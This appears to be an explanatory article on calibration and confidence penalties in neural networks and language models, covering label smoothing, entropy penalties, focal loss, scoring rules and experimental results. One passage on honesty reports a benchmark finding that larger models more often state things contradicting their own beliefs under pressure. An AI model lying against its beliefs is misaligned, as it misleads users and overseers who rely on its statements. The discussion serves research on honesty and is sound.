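# Does penalizing model confidence make AI systems more honest, or only less informative?

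## What it means for a model's confidence to be honest and informative

A classifier is a computer program that learns from examples to choose among a fixed set of answers, such as which animal a photograph shows, whether an email is spam or, in a language model, which word or fragment of a word comes next. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which give a probability for every possible answer. People and other programs act on these probabilities. For example, a hospital might pass a scan to a radiologist whenever the top probability falls below 90%. How well that rule works depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

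Networks trained in the ordinary way tend to give probabilities that are too high. For about a decade, researchers have tried to lower them during training, for example by softening the correct labels (label smoothing) or by adding a term to the training objective that rewards spread-out probabilities (a confidence penalty). The resulting probabilities are lower, but this may be because they fit the facts better or merely because they have all moved towards the middle. Many of the terms used to distinguish these cases come from weather forecasting.

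### How a network arrives at a probability

For each possible answer, the last layer of a network produces a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides the result by the total over all answers:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of answer i and pᵢ is its probability. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The network's reported confidence is the probability of its top answer, here 84.4%. Doubling the logits doesn't change the top answer but raises the reported confidence to 98.0%.

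Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how widely the probability is spread. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest, at ln K, when all K answers are equally likely. In the example, entropy is 0.52 out of a maximum of 1.10, and doubling the logits cuts it to 0.11.

During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the model's probability for answer i and qᵢ is the target probability. Ordinary targets are "one-hot", meaning 1 for the correct label and 0 for everything else. The loss is then −ln p, where p is the model's probability for the correct label.

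### Why ordinary training pushes towards certainty

Suppose the first answer in the example is correct. The loss is then 0.17. Doubling the logits lowers it to 0.02, and tripling them lowers it to 0.003. The loss falls even though the network already had the right answer and has learned nothing new about the picture. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is pᵢ − qᵢ, so the slope for the correct logit reaches zero only when that answer's probability is exactly 1, which no finite logit can produce.

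*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that training keeps raising the confidence of a logistic regression model when a straight boundary can divide the data without error. No finite weights minimize cross-entropy on such data, so the weights grow without limit, roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and the logits grow with them. The boundary also keeps moving towards the position with the widest margin between the classes, so long training can continue to improve the answers while it inflates the confidence. The proof covers only linear models and one restricted kind of deep network, so it is only a guide to how large networks behave.

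Experiments on large networks fit the pattern. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% but the cross-entropy got worse, which means the network classified more images correctly while its probabilities became less reliable. They explain this with the arithmetic above. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, only higher confidence can lower the loss further. Deeper and wider networks showed larger gaps between confidence and accuracy, though Guo and colleagues did not claim a cause. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) lists scarce, noisy and unbalanced training data as other possible causes.

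### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that compares 123 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts of 40 to 49%, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were a little low. For a classifier, the event is that its top answer is right, so if it is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers given at 80% confidence are correct. This definition doesn't cover the probabilities given to the other answers, and Silva Filho and colleagues warn that it is a much weaker requirement than calibration of the whole set.

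The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

ECE's reliance on bins is a weakness. If a network is overconfident on half the answers in a bin and underconfident on the other half, the errors can cancel and make the bin look well calibrated. ECE also changes with the number and width of the bins, so small differences between two methods deserve little weight.

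Temperature scaling is the simplest way to reduce overconfidence. After training, an engineer divides all logits by a single constant, the temperature, chosen to minimize cross-entropy on examples that the network did not train on. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the logits 3, 1 and 0 give a reported confidence of 63% instead of 84%. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising the temperature always raises a classifier's entropy, and that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the top answer. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, it reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. Adjusting one constant thus removed nearly all of that network's miscalibration without retraining, so any penalty applied during training has to be judged against temperature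 scaling.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Calibration is easy to fake. A model that is right 80% of the time can be perfectly calibrated by assigning 80% confidence to every answer, however easy or hard the question. Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) call this cheating in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*. Identical confidence scores don't help users decide which answers to double-check.

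The constant figure lacks refinement, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of refinement is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 50% means no information, and 100% means perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it does not measure whether they are too high or too low overall.

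Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, collected published AUROCs for language models on factual questions and found most between 70% and 85%, well short of a perfect 100%. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong on 25% of questions and had an AUROC of 71%. To reduce its error rate to 5% by refusing low-confidence questions, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 85%, the loss was still about 28%.

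### Scores that reward the true probability

Neither ECE nor AUROC is enough alone, and there is an older family of measures that covers both properties. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. The best-known example dates from 1950 and bears the name of its inventor, Brier, who wanted a score that forecasters could not game. For a confidence p in an answer, the Brier score is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score works out as

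(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part is beyond the forecaster's control, and the first disappears only when p equals q. Many natural-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between p and y, and the true chance is 80%, an honest report of 80% has an expected penalty of 0.32, while a report of 100% has one of only 0.20, so the score rewards forecasters for exaggerating.

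Cross-entropy is also proper, yet networks trained on it end up overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro offer overfitting as one likely reason. A proper loss is best at the true probabilities when averaged over the whole population of cases. But a training set contains a finite number of cases, often with one label each, and a large enough network can drive the loss on those cases towards zero by being certain of all of them. They add that, in theoretical work on large models, calibration does not simply worsen as models grow.

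Language models provide evidence that the loss does not itself cause miscalibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested base models, which are trained only to predict text. They sampled many answers to each question and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models that replied in a word or a sentence were well calibrated. The researchers suggest this is because training on text tends to find simple adjustments that reduce the loss. If answers at 70% confidence were right only 60% of the time, for example, lowering that confidence would be such an adjustment. They prove part of this argument and conjecture the rest. Later tuning with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards, broke the calibration, as did having the model reason step by step before answering.

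### Three forecasters and one hundred questions

The average Brier score splits exactly into two parts. Group the answers by reported confidence, and let aₖ be the accuracy in group k, pₖ the confidence and wₖ the group's share of all answers. Then

Brier = Σ wₖ (pₖ − aₖ)² + Σ wₖ aₖ(1 − aₖ)

The first sum is the calibration term and the second is the refinement term. For both, lower is better. *Calibeating* (2022) shows that the refinement term is the lowest Brier score anyone can reach by changing the confidence figure for each group while keeping the groups the same.

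Three hypothetical forecasters answer the same 100 questions and get the same 80 right. Forecaster A reports 80% confidence every time. Forecaster B reports 95% on 60 questions and gets 57 of them right, then reports 57.5% on the other 40 and gets 23 right. Forecaster C splits the questions the same way but reports 99% on the 60 and 85% on the 40.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.134 |
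| AUROC | 50% | 78% | 78% |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0 | 0.031 |
| Refinement term | 0.160 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.126 | 0.157 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.504 |

The AUROC for B is calculated from the 80 × 20 = 1,600 possible pairs of one right answer and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 969 pairs, and another 562 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (969 + 281) / 1,600, or 78%. For C, ECE differs from the Brier score's calibration term because ECE averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, while the calibration term averages the squares of those gaps.

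B is clearly the best. C is badly calibrated, since it assigns 85% confidence to questions where the true rate is 57.5%, yet its Brier score is slightly better than that of A, which is perfectly calibrated. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes more heavily and puts C just behind A. Judged by ECE alone, A is level with B and far ahead of C.

C's fault is also easier to repair. Anyone with a record of C's past results can replace 99% with 95% and 85% with 57.5%, which turns C into B. Temperature scaling corrects part of the error. If every question has two possible answers, the best single temperature for C is about 1.9, which changes the two figures to 92% and 71% and cuts the ECE to 0.075. AUROC stays at 78% because scaling doesn't change the order of the questions. With three or more answers, the order can shift a little, since the top probability then depends on how the remaining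 logits are spread. A can't be repaired by adjusting its figures, because it gives 80% for all hundred questions and any correction would change them all to the same new figure.

Flattening can therefore do more lasting damage than overconfidence. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) tracked both terms of the same decomposition, calibration error and refinement error, while networks trained. They found that the two reach their lowest points at different times, so stopping at the lowest total loss is a compromise that minimizes neither. They recommend training for refinement and correcting calibration afterwards.

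### What honesty adds

A human forecaster is honest if they report the opinion they hold, but researchers disagree about how to apply the word to a machine. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) treats honesty as a form of calibration, in which a model's confidence on a question should equal the share of its possible answers to that question that are correct. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate honesty from correctness. By their definition, a model lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief, intending the receiver to accept it. If the belief itself is false, the model is inaccurate. They ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then test whether it contradicts itself under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 87%) but less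 honest (−60%).

The second definition suits the question of confidence penalties better, because a forecaster who sincerely holds a wrong opinion and reports it is mistaken, not dishonest. However, applying it requires establishing what the model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. The benchmark of Ren and colleagues also counts only explicit falsehoods and leaves out withheld information, although a model whose confidence figures have all drifted to the middle is closer to withholding information than to stating falsehoods.

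Scores alone cannot show whether a forecaster is honest. Forecaster A may have no idea which questions are hard, in which case 80% for every question is the most truthful report available. Or A may be able to tell the 60 easy questions from the 40 hard ones as well as B can, but withhold that information. A's stated confidence, ECE, AUROC and Brier score are the same in both cases. C is ambiguous in the same way, since 99% and 85% could be sincere overestimates or deliberate inflation.

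Judging a model's confidence requires three separate tests. Calibration is whether confidence matches accuracy on average. Separation is whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Faithfulness is whether the reported confidence matches what the model's internal state indicates about that particular answer. Only faithfulness bears directly on honesty, and a model can pass that test while failing the other two. Yona and colleagues, who argue for faithfulness as a goal in its own right, call a confidently stated error an "honest mistake" if the model's internal state was also confident.

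Overconfidence from ordinary training may well belong in that category. Training increased the logits because doing so kept reducing the loss, which explains the overconfidence without any motive to deceive. Nothing in this explanation implies that the network has a lower internal estimate than the one it reports. Lower confidence under a penalty is therefore not evidence that the model has become more honest.

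Measuring faithfulness is harder than measuring the other two. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares how decisive a model's wording is with three estimates of its internal confidence. The first uses hidden states (the activity inside the network) and token probabilities, the second uses token probabilities alone, and the third uses how consistent the model is when it reasons again from the same point. On a set of expert-level questions that QwQ-32B answered correctly 11% of the time, the three estimates averaged 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70, respectively. Some of that difference comes from scaling, because the estimate from token probabilities alone has no natural upper limit and Gani and colleagues rescaled it to between 0 and 1. Even so, the same wording can look faithful against one estimate and too cautious against another.

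## What each penalty asks a model to report

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so a model that minimizes it over all possible cases reports the true probabilities. Adding a term that rewards spread-out probabilities moves the report that minimizes the loss away from the true probabilities. The form of that term determines how far the report moves and whether a user can recover the true probabilities from it.

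### Label smoothing

Label smoothing began as one short section of a paper on the design of image classifiers. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, had two worries about one-hot targets. A network that learns to give full probability to every training label may do badly on new images. It also develops very large gaps between its logits, which they thought made it slow to adapt. Their remedy mixes each one-hot target with an equal share for all K labels:

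target = (1 − α) · one-hot + α/K

With four labels and α = 0.1, the target is 92.5% for the correct label and 2.5% for each of the others. Replacing one training label in ten with a random draw from all four would produce the same targets on average. The loss on an example is now lowest at a finite gap, when the correct logit is about 3.6 above the rest. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, α = 0.1 lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

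Szegedy and colleagues also write the new loss as the sum of the ordinary cross-entropy, weighted by 1 − α, and a cross-entropy against the uniform distribution, weighted by α. The second term does not depend on the correct label and is lowest when the model gives each of the K answers probability 1/K.

### The confidence penalty

Szegedy and colleagues mentioned that negative entropy would be another, non-equivalent way to measure distance from the uniform distribution, but they did not try it. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, did. They took the idea from reinforcement learning, where an entropy bonus keeps a system exploring, and subtracted a multiple of the entropy from the usual loss:

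loss = −ln p(correct label) − β · H(p)

"Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions" treats a network's output probabilities, including those for wrong answers, as its knowledge. A network that is given a picture of a BMW and assigns "Audi" a probability of one in a thousand and "carrot" one in a billion has learned more than a network with those two figures swapped. Training that pushes the probability of every wrong answer towards zero can erase such distinctions.

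The two penalties are closely related. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(a‖b) = Σ aₖ ln(aₖ/bₖ), measures how far a distribution b is from a distribution a, and it usually changes if a and b trade places. Write u for the uniform distribution. Apart from constants and overall scale, the losses are

label smoothing: cross-entropy + α/(1 − α) · D(u‖p)

confidence penalty: cross-entropy + β · D(p‖u)

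The direction of the divergence matters most when the model is nearly certain. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. D(u‖p), which label smoothing uses, is 2.08, and D(p‖u), which the confidence penalty uses, is 1.22. If the top probability rises to 99.97% and the others fall to 0.01%, D(u‖p) climbs to 5.52, while D(p‖u) only reaches 1.38, just under its maximum of ln 4, or about 1.39. Label smoothing therefore penalizes extreme confidence more and more heavily, even after the confidence penalty has almost stopped growing.

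### What an ideal model would report

Consider a model with unlimited data and capacity, and let q be the true probabilities of the answers for some input. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, show that training with smoothed labels amounts to ordinary training on a distorted version of the world, so the ideal report is

p = (1 − α)q + α/K

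With K = 4 and α = 0.1, a true probability of 70% becomes 65.5% and certainty becomes 92.5%. A true 25% doesn't change, and a true 10% rises to 11.5%.

For the confidence penalty, the ideal report is the point where the slope of the loss with respect to every logit is zero. Cross-entropy contributes pₖ − qₖ, and the entropy of the output has slope pₖ(−ln pₖ − H(p)). Subtracting β times the latter and setting the result to zero gives

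qₖ = pₖ[1 + β(H(p) + ln pₖ)]

The formula calculates the true probabilities from the model's report. Suppose there are two answers, β is 0.1 and the model reports 90% for one of them. The entropy is 0.325 and ln 0.9 is −0.105, so the true probability of that answer is 0.9 × (1 + 0.1 × 0.220), or 92%. Calculating the best report from the true probabilities requires a numerical search, but there is exactly one best report because the loss is strictly convex in p.

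The table gives the ideal reports for a question with two possible answers.

| True probability | Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | Confidence penalty, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 68% | 68% | 60% |
| 90% | 86% | 88% | 71% |
| 99% | 94% | 98% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 99.995% | 78% |

When a model is 70% confident, the two milder penalties have almost the same effect on the confidence it reports. When it is certain, label smoothing lowers its reported confidence by five points, while the confidence penalty barely lowers it. Only a large β puts a real cap on reported confidence.

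Pereyra and colleagues also describe a version that penalizes an output only when its entropy falls below a threshold. If the true probabilities have entropy above that threshold, they incur no penalty and remain the best report. The penalty therefore distorts reports only on inputs where the model has good reason to be confident. This version trained faster in their early experiments, but it adds a second setting to tune, and they used the simpler form for most of the work.

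### Working back to the truth

Anyone who knows α or β can reverse these distortions and recover the true probabilities. For label smoothing, the inverse is q = (p − α/K)/(1 − α), which turns 65.5% back into 70%. For the confidence penalty, the formula above is already the inverse. Neither penalty changes which answer has the highest probability. An ideal penalized model therefore loses no information. Like forecaster C, it gives wrong but correctable probabilities, although it errs toward too little confidence.

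Temperature scaling can only approximate this correction, because it applies one temperature to every prediction and the temperature needed depends on the true probability. With two answers and α = 0.1, recovering a true probability of 70% takes a temperature of 0.89, recovering 90% takes 0.83, and no positive temperature recovers 100%.

Repairing the reports under the confidence penalty also requires the probabilities of all the answers. Label smoothing applies the same increasing linear function to every probability, so it preserves the order of the top probabilities across inputs. The confidence penalty depends on the entropy of the whole distribution, so with three or more answers, two inputs with the same true top probability can get different top reports. At β = 1, true probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) lead to a top report of 47.8%, while (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) leads to 46.4%. The order can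 even reverse, since an input with true probabilities of (0.62, 0.19, 0.19) gets a top report of 47.4%, below the first input's 47.8%, although its top answer is more likely to be right. Even with a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the two inputs with a true top probability of 60% get different top reports, 59.1% and 57.6%.

Most users see only the reported confidence, so they cannot correct this. The discrepancies are small in these examples, but they mean that a confidence penalty can slightly worsen the ranking of answers even in a perfectly trained model.

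### Focal loss, and penalties that do not distort

Focal loss is related to the confidence penalty. It multiplies the ordinary loss on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct label, so examples that the model already classifies correctly and confidently get little weight. Its inventors wanted to stop easy, common cases from dominating the training of object detectors. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) shows that focal loss trades off closeness to the labels against the entropy of the output, and that γ weights the entropy as β does in the confidence penalty.

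In *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) worked out which reported probabilities minimize expected focal loss. The ideal model still ranks the most likely answer first, but for any γ above zero, its reported probabilities generally differ from the true ones. Whenever its reported confidence is between 50% and 100%, that confidence is too low. With two possible answers, their inverse formula implies that a report of 80% corresponds to a true probability of 92% at γ = 1 and nearly 98% at γ = 2. With many possible answers and low confidence, the ideal report can instead be too high, so focal loss does not reliably lower confidence. When an answer is certain, the ideal report is still 100%.

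A penalty can be added to a score without distorting the forecaster's report. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) proves that a strictly proper score, for which the true probability is the only best report, stays strictly proper when any proper penalty is added. Its example is a fixed charge whenever the forecaster's top answer turns out wrong. A forecaster can reduce the expected charge only by naming the most likely answer. The terms in label smoothing and the confidence penalty do not depend on the outcome, and a forecaster can always reduce them by moving its report towards uniform.

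### Why real networks depart from the ideal

Real networks overfit their finite training data. With four classes and α = 0.1, a network that has memorized its training set minimizes the smoothed loss by reporting 92.5% on every training example, easy or hard, which is as uninformative as the 100% that one-hot targets encourage. The formulas above do not cover how the network generalizes to new inputs. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, stress that the result for label smoothing, lower confidence with the ranking unchanged, carries over to real networks only for inputs that the model has learned well.

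The exact inverse can produce impossible probabilities, as Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023) point out in *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification*. With K = 4 and α = 0.1, an ideal model never reports more than 92.5%, but a real one might report 96%, which the inverse turns into 103.9%.

Finite data also provide the main argument for penalties. If overfitting pushes confidence up and a penalty pushes it down, the errors can cancel. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found evidence of this when they applied their inverse to networks trained with focal loss. On SVHN, a large set of photographs of house numbers, the inverse greatly improved the calibration of a 110-layer network, as the theory predicts. On the smaller CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, it made calibration worse, because the penalty had been offsetting real overconfidence. The most useful penalty grew with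 the risk of overfitting. On CIFAR-10 the best γ was 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for 20 layers and 2 for 110 layers, and it rose to 3 when the largest network had only a tenth of the data. In further tests on 30 datasets, focal loss did worse than plain cross-entropy on most of them, so the errors can't be relied on to cancel.

Pereyra and colleagues found similar evidence in experiments on next-word prediction. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average cross-entropy on new text, so it rewards reporting true probabilities. A confidence penalty with β = 2 lowered perplexity from 78.4 to 74.7, and label smoothing lowered it to 76.6. With β = 2, an ideal model choosing between two answers would never report more than about 68% confidence in either. A penalty that strong could hardly have improved the score unless the unpenalized network was badly overfitted.

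*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, label smoothing is equivalent to starting with a Bayesian prior that favors no answer and then updating on the label. At α = 0.1, the prior has the weight of one-ninth of a label, divided equally among the answers. Some caution of this kind is sensible after seeing one label. But a genuine prior has less influence as evidence accumulates, whereas smoothing would distort the average of a thousand labels for the same input exactly as much as it distorts a single label.

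Yamasaki and Tanaka tested whether the lower confidence is useful in itself. They applied the smoothing formula to the model's output as well as to the target, so that the two shifts cancel and the model again does best by reporting the true probability. In their neural network experiments, this version gave better probabilities and better classifications than ordinary label smoothing. They also showed theoretically, for two classes, that the altered loss uses data less efficiently when the model can represent the truth but is more robust when it cannot. On this account, any benefit of label smoothing comes from the robustness, and the underconfidence is an avoidable side effect.

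### When the labels are wrong

Mislabeled data should be the worst case for label smoothing, because smoothing acts like adding more random labels. Suppose that a fifth of the labels in a dataset with 100 classes are drawn at random. A picture that is certainly a cat is then labeled "cat" 80.2% of the time, so an ideal model trained on these labels reports 80.2%. Smoothing with α = 0.1 lowers the report to 72.3%. Lukasik and colleagues compare smoothing with backward correction, an established method that estimates the label noise and subtracts its effect. Label smoothing has nearly the same formula with the sign reversed.

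Label smoothing still helped when researchers made a fifth of the training labels random and measured accuracy on clean test images. On CIFAR-100, it raised the accuracy of a 32-layer network from 57.1% to 60.7%. Backward correction, which has stronger theoretical support, lowered accuracy to 53.9% in the same comparison, although it did better at stronger settings. Label smoothing's gain came partly from images with false labels in the training set. At α = 0.2, the network assigned 53% of these images to their true class, up from 40%, and repeated the false label for 8%, down from 18%.

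Lukasik and colleagues explain this by smoothing's effect on the weights. In a linear model with a squared loss and centered data, smoothing multiplies the weights by 1 − α. Smaller weights make it harder for a few false labels to shift the boundary between classes. They demonstrated this on a synthetic two-class problem, where false labels moved the boundary towards one class and smoothing moved it back. They acknowledge that deep networks are more complicated and that nobody has yet connected this account to the analysis of the ideal report.

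At α = 0.2, label smoothing made the network more accurate but its probabilities less truthful, raising the calibration error from 0.111 to 0.156. According to *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022), *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) found that label smoothing flattens the estimated probabilities too much when the noise is heavy, which can make a network less robust.

### One family of penalties

If the benefit comes from discouraging overfitting, the exact form of the penalty may not matter much. Meister, Salesky and Cotterell tested this in *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020). They built a continuous family of penalties ranging from the confidence penalty to label smoothing. They then trained translation and summarization systems with penalties from across this range at many strengths, and scored the translations by BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

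On one German-to-English benchmark, the unpenalized system scored 35.7. The best system with label smoothing scored 37.2, and the best systems with the confidence penalty and with a penalty from the middle of the family both scored 37.5. The trained model's entropy predicted the score better than the type of penalty did. Normalized mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, was about 0.25 for entropy and about 0.05 for penalty type. Meister and colleagues conclude that there is nothing special about label smoothing. Their data suggest this is slightly too strong, since the type of penalty still had a statistically significant effect at a given entropy, and the best label smoothing system had half the entropy of the best confidence penalty system.

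Unlike the confidence penalty, label smoothing uses a KL divergence that becomes infinite if the model gives any word zero probability, so the model can never rule a word out. This suits language poorly, because most words are impossible at most points in a sentence. Among models of nearly equal entropy, those trained with the confidence penalty gave 54% of words a probability below about 1 in 22,000, compared with 38% for those trained with label smoothing.

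The translation experiments also show that a model's top answer can stay as good, or improve, while its probabilities get worse. Higher-entropy models often gave the human translation a lower probability, even as their own translations improved. When the system always chose the likeliest next word, the lowest-entropy models scored 32.8 and the highest-entropy models 33.1. When it drew words at random according to their probabilities, the score fell from 26.0 to 1.5. The formula for the ideal report shows how this can happen. With α = 0.1, the ideal report spreads a tenth of the probability evenly over the whole vocabulary at every step, so a 20-word sentence has only a 12% chance of containing no word drawn from that tenth. Meister and colleagues suggest sampling at a lower temperature, which would make unlikely words rarer.

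## When penalties improve calibration and when they do not

In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) tested whether label smoothing can offset a network's overconfidence, using two image datasets and English-to-German translation. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of a plain network, the same network after temperature scaling, and a network trained with label smoothing.

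| Task | Plain network | Plain, temperature scaled | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| Translation | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

Label smoothing removed between half and five-sixths of the calibration error. Temperature scaling required no retraining and removed slightly more in every case, although Müller and colleagues did not tune the smoothing strength α much on ImageNet.

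The value of α is a poor guide to how much confidence smoothing removes. On CIFAR-100, the plain network's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 15 points on average. With α = 0.05, the target for the correct label is only 5 points below certainty, yet that gap shrank by at least 12.6 points. The likely reason is how softmax converts logits to probabilities. The smoothed loss is lowest when the correct logit is about 7.6 above the rest, while one-hot targets let that lead grow without limit. With 100 classes, if an unfamiliar image halves the lead, a network that started with a lead of 7.6 drops from 95% confidence to 31%, while one that started with a lead of 15 is still 95% confident. A small change in the target can therefore have a large effect on new images, so engineers have to choose α by trial and error.

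### Better translations from worse probabilities

In translation, label smoothing improved both the BLEU score and the ECE, but it worsened the cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the network gives to each word of a human translation. When Müller and colleagues varied the temperature of the networks trained with and without smoothing, the one trained without smoothing had the better cross-entropy at every temperature they tried.

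Cross-entropy is a proper score, so this result means the plain network's probabilities were closer to the truth overall. ECE did not show the difference because it measures calibration only for the top word at each step. After temperature scaling, the plain network had the same ECE as the smoothed one, so the top word's calibration cannot explain the gap in cross-entropy.

There are two possible explanations. The smoothed network may have learned less about which words are likely. Or it may have learned as much, but its probabilities for the less likely words are distorted because smoothing trains it to spread a tenth of the probability over the whole vocabulary, which no temperature can exactly undo. For an ideal model, this distortion raises cross-entropy by at most −ln 0.9, or 0.105 per word. Müller and colleagues cite earlier results for the same type of network in which smoothing raised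 perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92, a difference in cross-entropy of 0.052. Distortion alone could explain a difference of that size, so the result doesn't prove that the network learned less. Inverting the smoothing exactly would help to separate the two explanations, but the comparison varied only the temperature.

The gain in BLEU is separate from calibration. The translation system used beam search, which builds several candidate sentences and keeps the most probable, so changing the probabilities can change the translation. Raising the plain network's temperature improved its BLEU score a little, but not to the level of the smoothed network. Smoothing helped translation in a way that temperature scaling could not, but it did not make the probabilities more accurate.

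### Language models after instruction tuning

Some early language models had little overconfidence to correct. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Desai and Durrett found that BERT and RoBERTa, two models built for tasks such as classifying text, were well calibrated after fine-tuning. Chat models go through instruction tuning, which trains them on examples of requests and good responses. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* reports that this step makes models visibly overconfident across several instruction datasets.

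The researchers tuned three open models on three such datasets, with and without smoothing at α = 0.1. They then tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The table gives the ECE without smoothing, then with it.

| Tuning data | Mistral-7B | LLaMA3-8B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu3 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
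| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Accuracy never changed by more than 1.1 percentage points. ECE also fell in every comparison on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. One pair of HellaSwag results is identical to the last digit for Mistral-7B and Gemma2-2B, which looks like a copying error, but ECE fell in all the other comparisons too.

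These are large improvements in calibration, but the researchers did not measure refinement. They report accuracy and two kinds of calibration error, but no AUROC or proper score. The smoothed models could therefore resemble forecaster A, with a low ECE but confidence that does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also did not report results for the unsmoothed models after temperature scaling, so their results do not show that smoothing was the better remedy.

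### Can a small model be overconfident?

Smoothing helped some models much less than others. Among three LLaMA3 models, it clearly improved the calibration of the one with 8 billion parameters, but the gain was smaller at 3 billion and smaller still at 1 billion. To explain this, the paper starts with how a language model computes its logits. The model represents the text so far as a hidden vector of D numbers, then multiplies it by a matrix with one column for each of the V words or word fragments in its vocabulary. If no number in the hidden vector is larger than σₕ, and the matrix stretches vectors by a factor of at most σ_C, then the vector of logits is at most σ_C · σₕ · √D long.

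This limits how far one logit can rise above the others. The sharpest possible distribution has one high logit and makes all the rest equal, with a gap g of about σ_C · σₕ · √D between them. The highest confidence the model can reach is then

1 / (1 + (V − 1) · e^(−g))

With a gap of 12, the limit is 84% for a vocabulary of 32,000 and 39% for one of 256,000. Making the hidden vector 78% longer raises the gap to 16 and the two limits to 99.6% and 97%. In the paper, the same result also appears as a minimum entropy, which rises with vocabulary size and falls quickly as the hidden vector grows. A small model with a large vocabulary may therefore be unable to reach high confidence. Smoothing then has little overconfidence to remove, and it cannot correct underconfidence because it only pulls probabilities towards uniform.

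The bound fits poorly with the results for Gemma2-2B. This model has a vocabulary of 256,000 and a hidden vector of only 2,304 numbers, so it should have been hard to make overconfident. Yet it was by far the most overconfident of the three models on MMLU and gained the most from smoothing. The paper attributes this to a feature of Gemma2 that squeezes logits into a fixed range. But by the paper's theorem, smaller logits raise the minimum entropy, which should make overconfidence harder.

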